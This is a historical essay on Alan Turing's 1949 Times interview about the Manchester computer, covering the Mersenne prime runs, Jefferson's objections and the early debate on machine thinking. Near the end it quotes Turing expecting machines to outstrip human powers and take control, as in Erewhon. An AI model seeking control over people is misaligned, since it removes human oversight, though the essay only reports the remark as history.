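# Turing's June 1949 Times interview and its prediction that machines would "compete on equal terms"

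## The Manchester computer and the telephone interview of June 1949

On Saturday 11 June 1949, The Times of London printed remarks by the mathematician Alan Turing about an experimental computer at Manchester University. Turing told the paper by telephone that he did not see why the machine should not enter any of the fields that the human intellect normally covers and "eventually compete on equal terms". He was responding to a lecture in London two days earlier, in which the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson denied that any existing or likely machine was the equal of a brain. The exchange prompted weeks of letters to the paper and contributed to Turing's 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the source of the Turing test.

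Turing was 36 and had already done most of his work on the theory of computers. In 1936 he had described the universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine if given a suitable program. He spent the war at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, working against the German Enigma cipher. He then designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory near London, but left because the laboratory was so slow to build it. Max Newman, the professor of pure mathematics at Manchester, brought him to the university. Newman had lectured to Turing at Cambridge and was the first person to read the 1936 paper. At Bletchley he had run the section that used the electronic Colossus machines against the Lorenz cipher, and by the end of the war he wanted a computer for pure mathematics.

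In 1946 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, granted Newman £20,000 for construction and £3,000 a year for salaries. This grant paid for Turing's post from the autumn of 1948. His title was Deputy Director of the Royal Society Computing Machine Laboratory, but the laboratory was one room and had no known Director, according to the University of Manchester's *The Mathematics Department and the Mark 1*. Jefferson was professor of neurosurgery at the same university, so the argument in The Times was between colleagues.

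### The machine

Engineers, not Newman or Turing, built the computer. F. C. Williams, an electrical engineer who had worked on wartime radar, found a way to store binary digits as spots on the screen of a cathode-ray tube. With Tom Kilburn and Geoff Tootill, he built a small test machine around this store, the "Baby". It ran its first program on 21 June 1948 and was the first working electronic computer to keep its program in its own memory. The Manchester Mark 1 grew out of it and came into use in April 1949.

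By June the Mark 1 had two storage tubes, which together held 128 "words" of 40 binary digits each, or a little over 5,000 digits. A rotating magnetic drum held about 41,000 more. The tubes and drum combined could store fewer than a thousand words of English prose. An ordinary instruction took 1.8 milliseconds, so the machine executed about 550 a second, and fewer when multiplying.

The computer was laborious to use. The paper-tape reader did not arrive until the autumn, so an operator set up each program on key switches and read the answer as a pattern of dots and dashes on the screen of a tube. The operator also had to halt the program to move numbers between the drum and the tubes by hand. Williams recalled about 25 years later that the drum was in the room above, and that the operator set some switches, ran to the bottom of the stairs and shouted up which track he was ready to receive.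 Brian Napper quotes this in the University of Manchester's *Newman's Contribution to the Mark 1 Machines*, but warns that Williams was trying to entertain and got many details wrong. Napper does confirm that transfers were manual until October 1949.

### The search for Mersenne primes

Newman wanted a problem from pure mathematics that would show what the machine could do, and he picked the Mersenne primes. These are prime numbers of the form 2^p − 1, where p is prime. The exponents 2, 3, 5 and 7 give the primes 3, 7, 31 and 127, but 11 gives 2,047, which is 23 × 89.

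In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of the exponents up to 257 that he believed gave primes. According to *A Brief History of the Investigations on Mersenne Numbers*, he made five mistakes, wrongly including 67 and 257 and omitting 61, 89 and 107. Checking his list meant testing 55 candidates, some of them enormous, and mathematicians did not finish until 1947. This was the "300-year-old sum" in the newspaper headlines.

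Nobody has to hunt for factors to do it. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas found a test in 1876 that D. H. Lehmer later put into its modern form. For an odd prime p, start from 4. Square the number, subtract 2, and keep only the remainder on division by 2^p − 1. Do this p − 2 times. If the last remainder is 0, then 2^p − 1 is prime; if it is anything else, it is not. For p = 5 the divisor is 31 and there are three rounds:

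- 4² − 2 = 14, which is less than 31, so the remainder is 14.
- 14² − 2 = 194, which is 6 × 31 + 8, so the remainder is 8.
- 8² − 2 = 62, which is 2 × 31 exactly, so the remainder is 0.

So 31 is prime. For p = 11, the nine rounds end on 1,736, which means 2,047 is not prime, although the test does not identify its factors.

The procedure suits a small computer very well. The program is one short loop, and a binary machine can find the remainder without dividing, by cutting off the last p binary digits and adding them to the number formed by the remaining digits. (With p = 5, for example, 194 is 11000010 in binary. The last five digits make 2, the first three make 6, and the sum is 8.) The length of the numbers is the hard part. To test 2^127 − 1, the machine has to square numbers of up to 127 binary digits. The Mark 1 had 40-digit words, so the program had to spread each number over four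 words and handle the carrying between them.

Newman specified the method, Kilburn and Tootill wrote the program, and it first ran in early April 1949. Turing then wrote a faster version. The search found no new prime. The largest known was still 2^127 − 1, which Lucas had established in 1876. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, explains in *Machines and Men's Minds*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, that the next Mersenne prime, 2^521 − 1, was out of the machine's range. A computer in Los Angeles found it in January 1952. The Manchester work did show that an electronic machine could complete a long calculation correctly. The best-known run, nine hours without an error, took place on the night of 16 to 17 June, almost a week after Turing spoke to The Times, so his remarks were not based on it.

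Journalists made much more of it. BBC News (1948) had presented the Manchester computer as an "electronic brain" that could determine in 25 minutes whether 2^127 − 1 was prime, or about twelve seconds for each of the 125 rounds, where a human brain would need six months. The narrator added that setting the machine up for such a problem took a week. The Times of 11 June announced an "answer found to 300 year-old sum", which was unfair to the human calculators, who had finished with Mersenne's list two years before. *The 300-year-old sum is 70 years old* (2019), by Turing's nephew Dermot Turing, reproduces the article's opening, in which the reporter wrote that Manchester had evolved a "workable 'brain'". Two days later the story had reached New Zealand, where *Successful Experiment With Mechanical Brain* (1949), a paragraph in the Chronicle (Levin), relayed the claim that a machine could now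 work out problems practically beyond anyone with pencil and paper.

### From the lecture to the article

Jefferson gave the Lister Oration, titled "The Mind of Mechanical Man", on Thursday 9 June. The Times reported it on page 2 the next morning under the headline "No mind for mechanical man", and quoted his call for a machine that could write a sonnet out of emotions it had felt. Jefferson also predicted that the Royal Society would never turn its gracious rooms into garages for these new fellows, meaning the machines. People took this as a dig at Newman, who was spending the Society's money.

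That Friday the paper sought a reply from Manchester. The best account comes from Lyn Newman, Max's wife, a writer who published as Lyn Irvine. She described the affair in a letter of 24 June 1949 to a friend, Antoinette Esher, and her son William printed the passage in a memoir in Communications of the ACM. Turing had no telephone, so The Times sent him a telegram asking him to ring its office, and a reporter interviewed him when he called. Max Newman was flying back from Belfast that day.

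The article came out on Saturday, on page 4. The reporter opened with the machine and the prime numbers, credited Williams with building the machine, and explained that it was now in the hands of Newman and Turing. Turing's remarks followed. *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves's study of the controversy behind Turing's 1950 article, gives the fullest transcription of them.

Turing began by playing down what the machine had done so far, telling the reporter it was "only a foretaste of what is to come" and a mere shadow of the future. (The Bank of England later put this sentence on the £50 note. McCarty (2021), in *a shadow and a foretaste*, wondered whether Turing was alluding to something, and the phrasing does have a biblical ring.) He said people would need some experience with the machine before they really knew its capabilities, and it might take years to settle down to the new possibilities.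 But he saw nothing to keep it out of any field that people normally cover with their intellect, and he thought it could one day compete there as an equal.

Turing then turned to Jefferson's example. "I do not think you can even draw the line about sonnets," he said, though he thought the comparison perhaps a little unfair, because a sonnet by a machine "will be better appreciated by another machine". He was joking about the machine reader, but he was also including poetry in his prediction.

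The reporter paraphrased the rest of Turing's remarks. Turing said the University was really interested in investigating the possibilities of machines for their own sake. Its research would try to find out how much intellectual activity a machine could manage, and "to what extent it could think for itself". The reporter ended by noting that Jefferson had disclosed the news of the experiments in his oration.

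Around midnight on Friday, before most people had seen The Times, a sub-editor from a local newspaper rang the Newmans for a story, and the calls went on all weekend. By Sunday Max Newman was getting gruff, and when he asked one caller what he wanted, the man replied that he wanted "only to photograph your brain."

Newman then wrote to The Times, in his wife's words, "trying to clear things up". She places his letter in the week after the article, which means the week beginning Monday 13 June. According to Dermot Turing, some writers to the paper explained how dull the 300-year-old sum really was and others defended the sanctity of the spirit. Newman's letter was probably one of the explanations, given his wife's account of its purpose. On 25 June the British Medical Journal published Jefferson's lecture with an editorial that repeated the sonnet remark, got Turing's initials wrong, and supposed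 he had not meant to be taken too seriously.

### How far to trust the printed words

Later writers disagree about how the interview came about. In one widely repeated version, Max Newman answered Jefferson with his own article in The Times, which included an interview with Turing. This can't be right if the letter from Newman's wife is accurate, because he was travelling on the Friday, was shocked by the article, and wrote to the paper afterwards to repair the damage. The article also refers to him in the third person, as one of two mathematicians in charge. Most likely someone conflated his letter of the following week with the report that provoked it.

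William Newman gives a different account in Communications of the ACM. Introducing his mother's letter, he writes that Turing had attracted the paper's attention by giving a talk about the Manchester research. William was a boy at the time and was writing some sixty years later. His mother, writing within two weeks, mentioned a telegram and a telephone call but no talk. The reporter named Jefferson's oration as the source of the news, so the talk that led to the story was Jefferson's rather than Turing's.

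Sources differ on the article's headline. Dermot Turing prints the extract under "The Mechanical Brain", Gonçalves cites the piece as "Calculus to sonnet", and McCarty takes "The Mechanical Brain" to be the name of a series. All three give the same remarks from the same day's paper, so they seem to refer to a single article with more than one heading. "Calculus to sonnet" may have been a lower heading, above the part where the subject changes from arithmetic to poetry.

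Turing's exact words are harder to establish, because nobody recorded the call. According to Lyn Newman, he stammered badly when he was nervous or puzzled, but the printed sentences are balanced and fluent, which suggests that the reporter tidied them. Newman called them "fantastic remarks attributed to Alan Turing", and "attributed" leaves room for doubt. She also thought him "wildly innocent about the ways of reporters", and wrote that seeing the paper was a great shock to him.

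Still, she did not write that he had been misquoted. An innocent man talking to a reporter is at least as likely to say what he thinks as to have words put into his mouth, and there is good evidence that Turing thought these things. He had already said something similar to the press in November 1946, when the Daily Telegraph reported his prediction that asking a machine a question would one day, possibly in 30 years, be as easy as asking a man. In the 1950 article, which he wrote himself and had months to consider, he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". This repeats the prediction of June 1949, including the words "eventually compete". He also returned to sonnets in the article, imagining an examiner questioning a machine about one it had written. In 1960 Jefferson was still retelling the joke about the machine's sonnet as something his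 friend Turing used to say, although he may have remembered it from the newspaper.

So the substance of Turing's remarks is reliable, but the exact wording is only fairly reliable. Modern transcriptions differ in minor ways, such as "any of the fields" for "any one of the fields", and some omit "perhaps" before "a little bit unfair". It would be unwise to rest an argument on a single adverb, because Turing stammered and a journalist took down his words over the telephone.

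The statement about the University's research deserves less trust, at least as a description of the University. It is outside the quotation marks, so the words are the reporter's. Hodges writes in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that finding out how far a machine could think for itself was in no way the laboratory's official purpose, and that neither Newman nor Williams would have put it like that. Newman's status report of October 1948, which the University of Manchester reprints, supports this. Newman gave the laboratory two fields of enquiry. One was the engineering of the machine, above all its memory. The other was the mathematical problem of "finding the best use of such machines" and their effect on mathematics itself. Neither field was machine thinking. Williams, who said in 1976 that he had never been interested in computing, only in computers, would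 have cared even less about it. By the summer of 1949 the government also had its own reasons for paying, since it had ordered a full-scale version from Ferranti and wanted computing power for the atomic bomb.

Part of what Turing said overlaps with Newman's report, because looking for the best use of the machines is close to investigating their possibilities for their own sake. The rest was Turing's own programme, which The Times printed as the University's. Newman was not hostile to it, and his son remembered him exploring avenues for artificial intelligence research with Turing on weekend visits. But he seems to have minded reading about it in the newspaper as if it were what the Royal Society had paid for.

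## What Turing predicted: any intellectual field, eventually, on equal terms

Turing told The Times that he saw nothing to stop the machine from entering "any one of the fields normally covered by the human intellect" and eventually competing on equal terms. Each phrase commits him to something different, and some commit him to very little. A reporter took the words down over the telephone, so it is safest to check them against what Turing himself wrote or broadcast. Most of that is in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Jack Copeland's edition of his papers and talks, which includes the 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

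### The sentence, phrase by phrase

Turing's prediction literally referred to the Manchester Mark 1, but he can't have meant the Mark 1 as it stood. He explained in a 1952 BBC discussion that if any machine can do some complicated job, the computer you started with can do it too, once you increase its storage. So he was talking about a kind of machine, suitably enlarged and programmed.

"Any one of the fields" has two meanings. On the weaker one, someone could make a machine to compete in any given field, though the chess machine might be useless at translation. On the stronger one, a single machine competes in all of them. The difference mattered less to Turing than it would to a maker of special-purpose machines, because a universal machine can store many programs, so one computer could hold a good program for every field. But some problems span several fields. Dating a manuscript may take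 Latin, chemistry and statistics together, and a separate program for each would not provide a way to combine them. The interview requires only the weaker meaning. In 1950 Turing wrote of "all purely intellectual fields", but also of "machines" in the plural, so that sentence doesn't show which meaning he intended either.

The phrase "normally covered by the human intellect" leaves out bodily skill. In 1950 Turing wrote that he did not wish to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In 1948 he had listed fields that would suit a machine without a body: games such as chess and poker, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these, but feared that it depended too much on sense organs and on moving about. A field can therefore be intellectual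 and still need a body to learn it. Jefferson's own work as a neurosurgeon required both intellect and bodily skill, because he had to work out where a tumour was and then remove it by hand.

"Compete" is a much stronger word than "enter", because it requires a machine to produce work that bears comparison with what people in the field produce. The Mark 1 had already entered number theory by testing Mersenne numbers. By 1948 Turing had tried something similar with chess, using what he called a paper machine, a person mechanically following written rules. It played a "not very bad" game, and he reported that a poor player might find it hard to tell whether the opponent was the paper machine or another poor player.

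Turing gave no date for when machines would "eventually" compete on equal terms. He did mention years in the interview, but he was talking about how long people might take to settle down to the new possibilities. By saying "I do not see why it should not", he indicated that he knew of no obstacle, but he did not promise a result.

This makes the prediction much easier to confirm than to refute. A machine that competes on equal terms in a field confirms it for that field, but failures, however many, can only make a claim about what will happen eventually look less likely. To refute Turing outright, a critic would need to show that people can do some intellectual task that no digital computer could do, however large it was and however it was programmed. Turing himself had proved in 1936 that there are classes of questions no machine can answer correctly in every case, but this counts against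 his prediction only if people can do better, and nobody had shown that they can. The prediction was still not empty, because eminent scientists in 1949 thought there was an obstacle.

### Three readings of "equal terms"

"On equal terms" is the vaguest phrase in the prediction. It could mean that judges in a blind test rate the machine's work as highly as good human work. It could also mean that the machine holds its own in an open contest, where everyone knows who the competitors are and the machine does the same task as people under the same rules. Or it could mean that the machine succeeds in the market, winning readers, customers or jobs that would otherwise go to people.

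The same machine could be equal to a human translator under blind judging, well below equal in an open contest and far ahead in the market. Suppose a publisher wants an English version of a 400-page Portuguese comic novel. It gives readers 100 single pages, each in two unlabelled versions, one by the machine and one by an experienced translator, and they prefer the machine's version 50 times. The machine then competes for a translation prize, in which each of forty competitors has three months to submit the whole book. It comes last because it has translated a running joke five different ways, which nobody could notice from single pages. Meanwhile, the machine's translation costs £50 and the translator's costs £8,000, and publishers use the machine for nine novels out of ten.

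Sales depend on price and taste as well as ability, so they can also understate what a machine can do. A machine's love sonnets might tie with human ones under blind judging, win an open competition and still sell no copies, because people who buy love sonnets want them from someone who has been in love.

Turing had used the phrase before. In his 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", he called it unfair to ask a brand-new machine to "compete on equal terms with a university graduate". A graduate has spent twenty years among other people, including teachers who were trying to change how he behaved. "On equal terms" here means with no allowance made for the machine, which is closest to an open contest, and Turing's complaint was that such a contest would be unfair until the machine had been to school. (The match also makes it more likely that the reporter took down this part of the sentence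 correctly.)

The other readings also have some support. The imitation game of 1950, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, is a form of blind judging. Turing's 1947 lecture supports the market reading, since he warned there that the experts who programmed computers might lose their work to them, and might defend their jobs by wrapping what they did in "well chosen gibberish". The open contest is still the best reading of the words, with blind judging as a way to keep prejudice out of the result. Turing's joke about the sonnet's machine reader points to a difficulty with both, because human judges may not be neutral.

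### Turing's grounds

Turing saw no obstacle mainly because of the universal machine, which he explained in his 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. The universal machine can imitate another machine by repeatedly consulting a description, written on its tape, of what that machine would do in every situation. All the complexity of the other machine is on the tape, so the same universal machine can do a new job when given a new program.

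In a BBC talk in May 1951, he applied this to brains:

1. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any calculating machine whose behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation.
2. The brain is a machine of that sort.
3. So a digital computer with a suitable program can behave like a brain.

Turing admitted that people could reasonably challenge the assumption about the brain. Nobody knew how to do the calculation, and the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued from quantum mechanics that it was impossible even in theory. Turing gave a partial answer at about this time in a letter to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, quoted in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024). If neurons behave partly at random, he wrote, a computer can calculate random samples of what they would do. He thought the difference between brain and machine was "largely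 a quantitative matter".

If the argument works, no intellectual field is closed to computers, but it doesn't show how to write a program for any of them. Turing compared the programmer to a man on a desert island trying to write a treatise on family life on Mars, who is short of paper and wouldn't know what to write if he had enough. He told Worsley that there might never be enough storage, or that there might be enough but people "just won't find an appropriate programme".

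Turing proposed to overcome the second difficulty with a learning machine, a computer that changes its behaviour through experience. A computer like the Mark 1 keeps its program in the same store as its numbers, so it can alter its instructions as easily as its data. In the 1948 report, Turing suggested that an infant's cortex is largely unorganised and that training organises it, and he tried the idea out on paper. His machine had a table of what to do in each situation, with many entries left uncertain. When the machine reached an uncertain entry, it made a random choice, which Turing wrote in pencil. A "pain" signal from the teacher cancelled all the pencilled entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent, in ink.

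After adding an external memory, Turing trained such a machine to act as a universal machine. But he first had to watch thousands of its steps to work out its internal layout, and he called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because nobody teaches a child that way. So by June 1949 he had a strong theoretical result about computers, an unproved assumption about brains and one laborious pencil-and-paper experiment.

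### Hartree and the Lovelace objection

The best-informed sceptic was Douglas Hartree, professor of mathematical physics at Cambridge. He supported computers, and had helped Newman get the Royal Society's money. But in November 1946 he wrote to The Times to protest the term "electronic brain". The Daily Telegraph interviewed him that month alongside Turing about the ACE, Turing's computer for the National Physical Laboratory. According to Gonçalves, who quotes the report, Hartree said the machine would always require a lot of thought from its operator, and denied that it could ever completely replace the human brain. He added that the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism".

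Hartree gave his reasons in a book, *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, published at about the time of Turing's interview. He wrote that "all the thinking has to be done beforehand" by the designer and the operator, though people would suppose that an "electronic brain" could think for itself. The machine follows its instructions exactly, even when they involve what looks like judgement. He had since found that Ada Lovelace had made this point, known as the Lovelace objection, a century earlier. She wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

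Hartree then conceded that the objection did not rule out equipment that would think for itself, or that could acquire something like a conditioned reflex as a basis for learning. He called whether this was possible in principle "a stimulating and exciting question", but it did not seem to him that the machines so far built or planned could do it. That is fairly close to Turing's position, and in 1950 Turing quoted the passage and said he thoroughly agreed with it. Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* follows the two men's dispute from 1946 to 1951 and presents it as a difference over how to interpret the digital computer as a new piece of science. They did differ on that, but Hartree had not ruled out a machine that could learn.

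By 1947 Turing had worked out his reply to the objection that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He accepted that a computer only carries out its instructions, since anything else would be a fault, but he denied that the person who gives the instructions must foresee the results. If the instructions allow the machine to modify them, they may in time change out of all recognition, and the machine is then like a pupil who has learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work. In the 1951 talk he pointed out that Lovelace had not written the word "only" in her statement of what a machine can do.

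Newman described a small example in the 1952 discussion. A computer is given a chess problem in which White must force mate in two moves. It picks White's first move at random and analyses the consequences. If the move fails, it prints "wrong move" and stops. If the move works, it prints the solution and replaces the instruction to choose at random with an instruction to try that move. From then on it gives the solution immediately, although the programmer never knew it.

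This simple example is enough to refute the strong form of the Lovelace objection, that the programmer must already know whatever the machine comes up with. It gives much less support to the equal-terms prediction. A program that finds a chess move by trial and error is not competing with a mathematician, and nothing in the example indicates that learning will keep improving until it reaches expert level in law or poetry. Turing's reply mostly answers an objection, but it also offers a way to get programs that no human knows how to write. Without that, the prediction would look hopeless for most fields.

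Gonçalves thinks Hartree may deserve some credit for Turing's idea of machine learning, because he finds no mention of it in Turing's work before the interviews of November 1946. The timing fits, but a gap in the surviving papers is weak evidence of where Turing got the idea.

In 1950 Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" to support his views, and that if he had, he would not have taken such pains to point out the fallacies in opposing ones. In the 1949 interview, he could justify saying little more than "I do not see why it should not".

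### The dated forecasts

On other occasions Turing was willing to give dates.

| Year | What Turing forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Asking a machine a question will be as easy as asking a man | Possibly in 30 years, so about 1976 |
| 1950 | After five minutes of the imitation game, an average questioner has at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly | In about 50 years, so about 2000 |
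| 1950 | Machines compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields" | No date, and only a hope |
| 1951 | It is extremely difficult to guess whether typed answers come from a man or a machine | Probably by the end of the century |
| 1951 | Machines think more intelligently than people | If ever, almost certainly within a millennium |
| 1952 | A machine stands a chance in the test "with no questions barred" | At least 100 years, so 2052 or later |

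The 1946 forecast is a Daily Telegraph reporter's paraphrase, and it concerns how easy it will be to ask a question rather than how good the answer will be. The first forecast of 1950 is more modest than it sounds, because a questioner who is right 70 per cent of the time is still doing much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Copeland notes in *The Essential Turing* that some later writers have reversed the figure, claiming Turing predicted that machines would fool people 70 per cent of the time.

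That forecast also included a store of about 10^9 binary digits, roughly half of Turing's estimate for the Encyclopaedia Britannica. This was nearly 22,000 times the roughly 46,000 digits that the Mark 1's tubes and drum held in mid-1949, and about 195,000 times what the tubes alone held. But by Turing's figures, the Manchester machine's store grew 150-fold in about two years, from 1,100 digits in July 1948 to about 165,000 in 1950. Reaching 10^9 from there would take a further increase of about 6,000-fold, or only one doubling every four years for fifty years.

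Turing expected programming to be the harder part. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That comes to about 1.1 × 10^9 digits if they work every day of the year. He concluded that a quicker method was desirable, and proposed teaching a machine like a child.

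Gonçalves reads the fifty-year forecast more as persuasion than as a plan for an experiment. In his view, the 30 per cent of wrong identifications is a rough, round figure representing a future culture in which people speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Turing did call his beliefs conjectures, and defended conjectures as useful for suggesting research. But he had calculated the storage and labour needed, so the forecast was more than rhetoric, even if the 30 per cent pass mark looks arbitrary.

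The forecasts seem consistent. The millennium is an outer limit on machines overtaking people, so it doesn't conflict with any of the earlier dates. The forecasts of 1950 and 1952 look fifty years apart, which Copeland explains by saying that the 1952 forecast concerns a more substantial success. This is reasonable, since fooling some average questioners for five minutes is much easier than holding out indefinitely. The phrase "no questions barred" explains less of the gap, because the questioner of 1950 could already ask about almost anything.

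The 1951 talk is harder to reconcile with the 1952 discussion. In May 1951 Turing thought that by about 2000 it would probably be extremely difficult to tell the machine's answers from a man's. Eight months later, he agreed with Newman that a machine would need at least a century to stand any chance. Perhaps he had become more cautious, or had in mind a much longer examination than in the talk. He may only have been conceding a point in conversation, and one spoken reply is weak evidence of what he believed.

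Turing gave none of these dates for the equal-terms prediction itself. The forecasts about questioning come closest, because he thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. But a machine can do well in the imitation game by answering like an ordinary person, who may write no poetry and be bad at sums, while competing in mathematics or poetry means competing with people who are good at it.

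## The objections of 1949 and Turing's answers

In the Lister Oration, Jefferson said we could not agree "that machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by a chance fall of symbols, and also knew that it had written it. He then said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, though it might signal these emotions, which he called "an easy contrivance". If both claims are right, no machine will ever equal a brain.

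### Jefferson's case against feeling machines

When Jefferson required a machine to have feelings to count as an equal, he was partly deciding what "equals" should mean, and he was free to set the standard high. But his denial that a mechanism can feel is a factual claim that needs evidence. He offered some from animals, which Gonçalves quotes at length.

Jefferson argued that nobody could explain animals or men "by studying nervous mechanics in isolation", because hormones complicate them and emotion colours thought. This is a good objection to the view that the nervous system alone explains a person, but it is weaker against the idea that a computer could think. A programmer could store a number for the level of a hormone, vary it during the day, and make the program's replies more quarrelsome when it is high. Jefferson could fairly reply that calculating a hormone's effects is different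 from feeling them. But he would also have to claim that feeling depends on the chemicals themselves and not only on their effects in the brain, and nobody in 1949 knew whether that was true.

Jefferson also discussed the mechanical tortoises of Grey Walter, a brain researcher. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2002) dates their design and construction to 1949. A New Zealand Press Association report, *American Brain Expert's Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities*, described a toy that Walter had made with microphones, photoelectric cells and instruments for measuring temperature. Jefferson imagined a similar tortoise that would shrink from bright light, cold, damp and loud noises. He said a good demonstrator might convince credulous people that it was real, but another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

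Jefferson's tortoise example is funny, but it doesn't support his conclusion. The real tortoise rejects the toy because of how the toy behaves, so a better toy might satisfy the tortoise, but Jefferson would still say that the better toy felt nothing.

His argument from speech has the same weakness. He took from Descartes the idea of telling people from machines by talking to them. Descartes argued in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. Programs that hold conversations have since refuted this claim, which concerns performance and has no bearing on whether those programs feel.

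Jefferson also worried that the idea of "thinking like machines" suited "certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and eroded religious belief. These are reasons to hope the idea is false. In 1960 he called the oration "a protest against jumping to conclusions", in a postscript that appears in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, by Garrison, Morton and Norman. The protest was reasonable, because nobody had shown that brains work like computers, but it didn't prove that no machine could ever feel.

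Even if Jefferson was right that a machine must feel to equal a brain, the equal-terms prediction could still come true. A machine that felt nothing could win poetry prizes, because judges can rank sonnets without knowing why they were written. His argument counts against the prediction only if writing good poetry requires feeling. He may have believed that it does. Wolfe Mays, in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), took his remark as a statement about what causes creative people to produce poetry, music and mathematics. But even if feeling causes people to write poems, a machine might be able to write them without it.

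### The joke about the machine's sonnet

Turing had joked that another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) reads this as satire on intellectuals who thought their own work was safe from machines. He finds that Turing made related arguments every year from 1947 to 1951. He also quotes Denis Williams, who knew Turing at Cambridge and said that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". This is good evidence that Turing meant something serious by the joke, but it doesn't establish what he meant.

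Turing's other writings suggest a simpler reading of his remark about sonnets. Readers enjoy a love sonnet partly because they have been in love, and a machine with a different history might write about things that matter only to machines. Similarly, Turing wrote in 1950 that any attempt to make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream would be idiotic, but that its inability to enjoy them mattered because it made friendship between people and machines harder. In a letter to Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves prints, he called a thinking machine "another species of the thinking genus".

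On this reading, the joke is a partial concession to Jefferson, since a machine might think and still write poems that don't move people. It also fits poorly with the equal-terms prediction, because a machine can't compete with poets for human readers if only machines enjoy its best work. By 1950 Turing had dropped the idea, and the sonnet-writing machine in his article that year has to satisfy a human examiner.

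### A monk, a medical journal and *Erewhon*

On 14 June The Times printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk of Downside Abbey. Gonçalves quotes parts of it. Trethowan urged "responsible scientists" to "dissociate themselves" quickly from Turing's programme. He wrote that even dialectical materialists would have to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines". He told readers who believed in human freedom to ask how far "the rulers of our country" shared Turing's opinions, or might come to share them.

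The Erewhonians, in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), destroyed their machines for fear that machines would evolve and become their masters. Trethowan worried about what would happen if Turing was right, or if powerful people thought he was, which is a different question from whether he was right.

The British Medical Journal's editorial of 25 June, "Mind, machine, and man", was calmer, and its writer doubted that Turing was serious about the sonnet. In the same issue, Max Newman tried to narrow the argument. He wrote that the first question was whether machines could imitate anything that deserved to be called thought, and how much, rather than whether they could imitate all kinds of thought, "logical, poetical, reflective". He thought mathematics was the most promising place to start. One convincing example would settle Newman's question but not Turing's prediction, which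 covered every intellectual field.

Turing answered the religious objection in 1950. He argued that God could give a soul to a machine, just as He could give one to an elephant if He saw fit, and that people who built such a machine would no more usurp His power to create souls than parents do. To those who merely hoped that machines couldn't think, because the consequences would be dreadful, he offered consolation instead of a refutation. He may have had Trethowan in mind, but he knew of the religious objection before Trethowan's letter, since he had mentioned in his 1948 report a religious belief that building such machines was "a sort of Promethean irreverence".

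Turing used Butler's image himself in a talk of about 1951. He expected great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control, as in *Erewhon*. He already knew the book when Trethowan mentioned it, since his mother remembered that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens. His 1950 article lists Butler's chapters on machines among its references.

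### The Manchester discussions

Dorothy Emmet, Manchester's professor of philosophy, held a seminar on the mind and the computing machine on 27 October 1949. Turing, Newman and Jefferson attended. Jack Copeland later edited the rough minutes as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had become professor of social studies, led the first session with a paper he had sent to Newman and Turing several weeks earlier.

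Polanyi argued from Gödel's theorem of 1931, which concerns formal systems, meaning sets of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. For any consistent system strong enough to do arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. So a system that proves only true statements about arithmetic can't prove it, and the sentence is therefore true. A person outside the system can follow this reasoning. A machine that proves theorems by fixed rules is a formal system, so Polanyi concluded that people can solve problems that machines can't.

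Newman replied that a definite rule produces the Gödel sentence, so a machine can produce it too. The machine can then add the sentence to its axioms, which creates a new system with its own Gödel sentence, and repeat the process. Polanyi later credited Turing with showing this at the seminar. The enlarged machine still misses a sentence at every stage, but a person can be sure that sentence is true only if he knows the system is consistent, and he may not know this for a very complicated system. In 1950 Turing added that a person who outdoes one machine in this way hasn't outdone all machines.

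Newman thought logic alone couldn't settle the matter. He found it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, which seemed to require "an original set of syntheses".

Polanyi also held that "a machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not". Turing answered that people called the mind unspecifiable only because nobody had specified it yet. He said that even with quite a simple machine, it would be impossible to work out what program someone had put in. His 1950 article gave the example of a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It took one sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. The machine was following rules that Turing had written, so a person may also follow rules that observers can't find.

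At the seminar, Turing distinguished the method a person consciously uses to add up a sum from the unconscious working of the nerves. His 1950 article made a related distinction between "rules of conduct", such as stopping at red lights, and "laws of behaviour", such as squeaking when pinched. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, but argued that people might still obey laws of behaviour, as machines do. Gonçalves traces this part of the article to the seminar, and the minutes support him.

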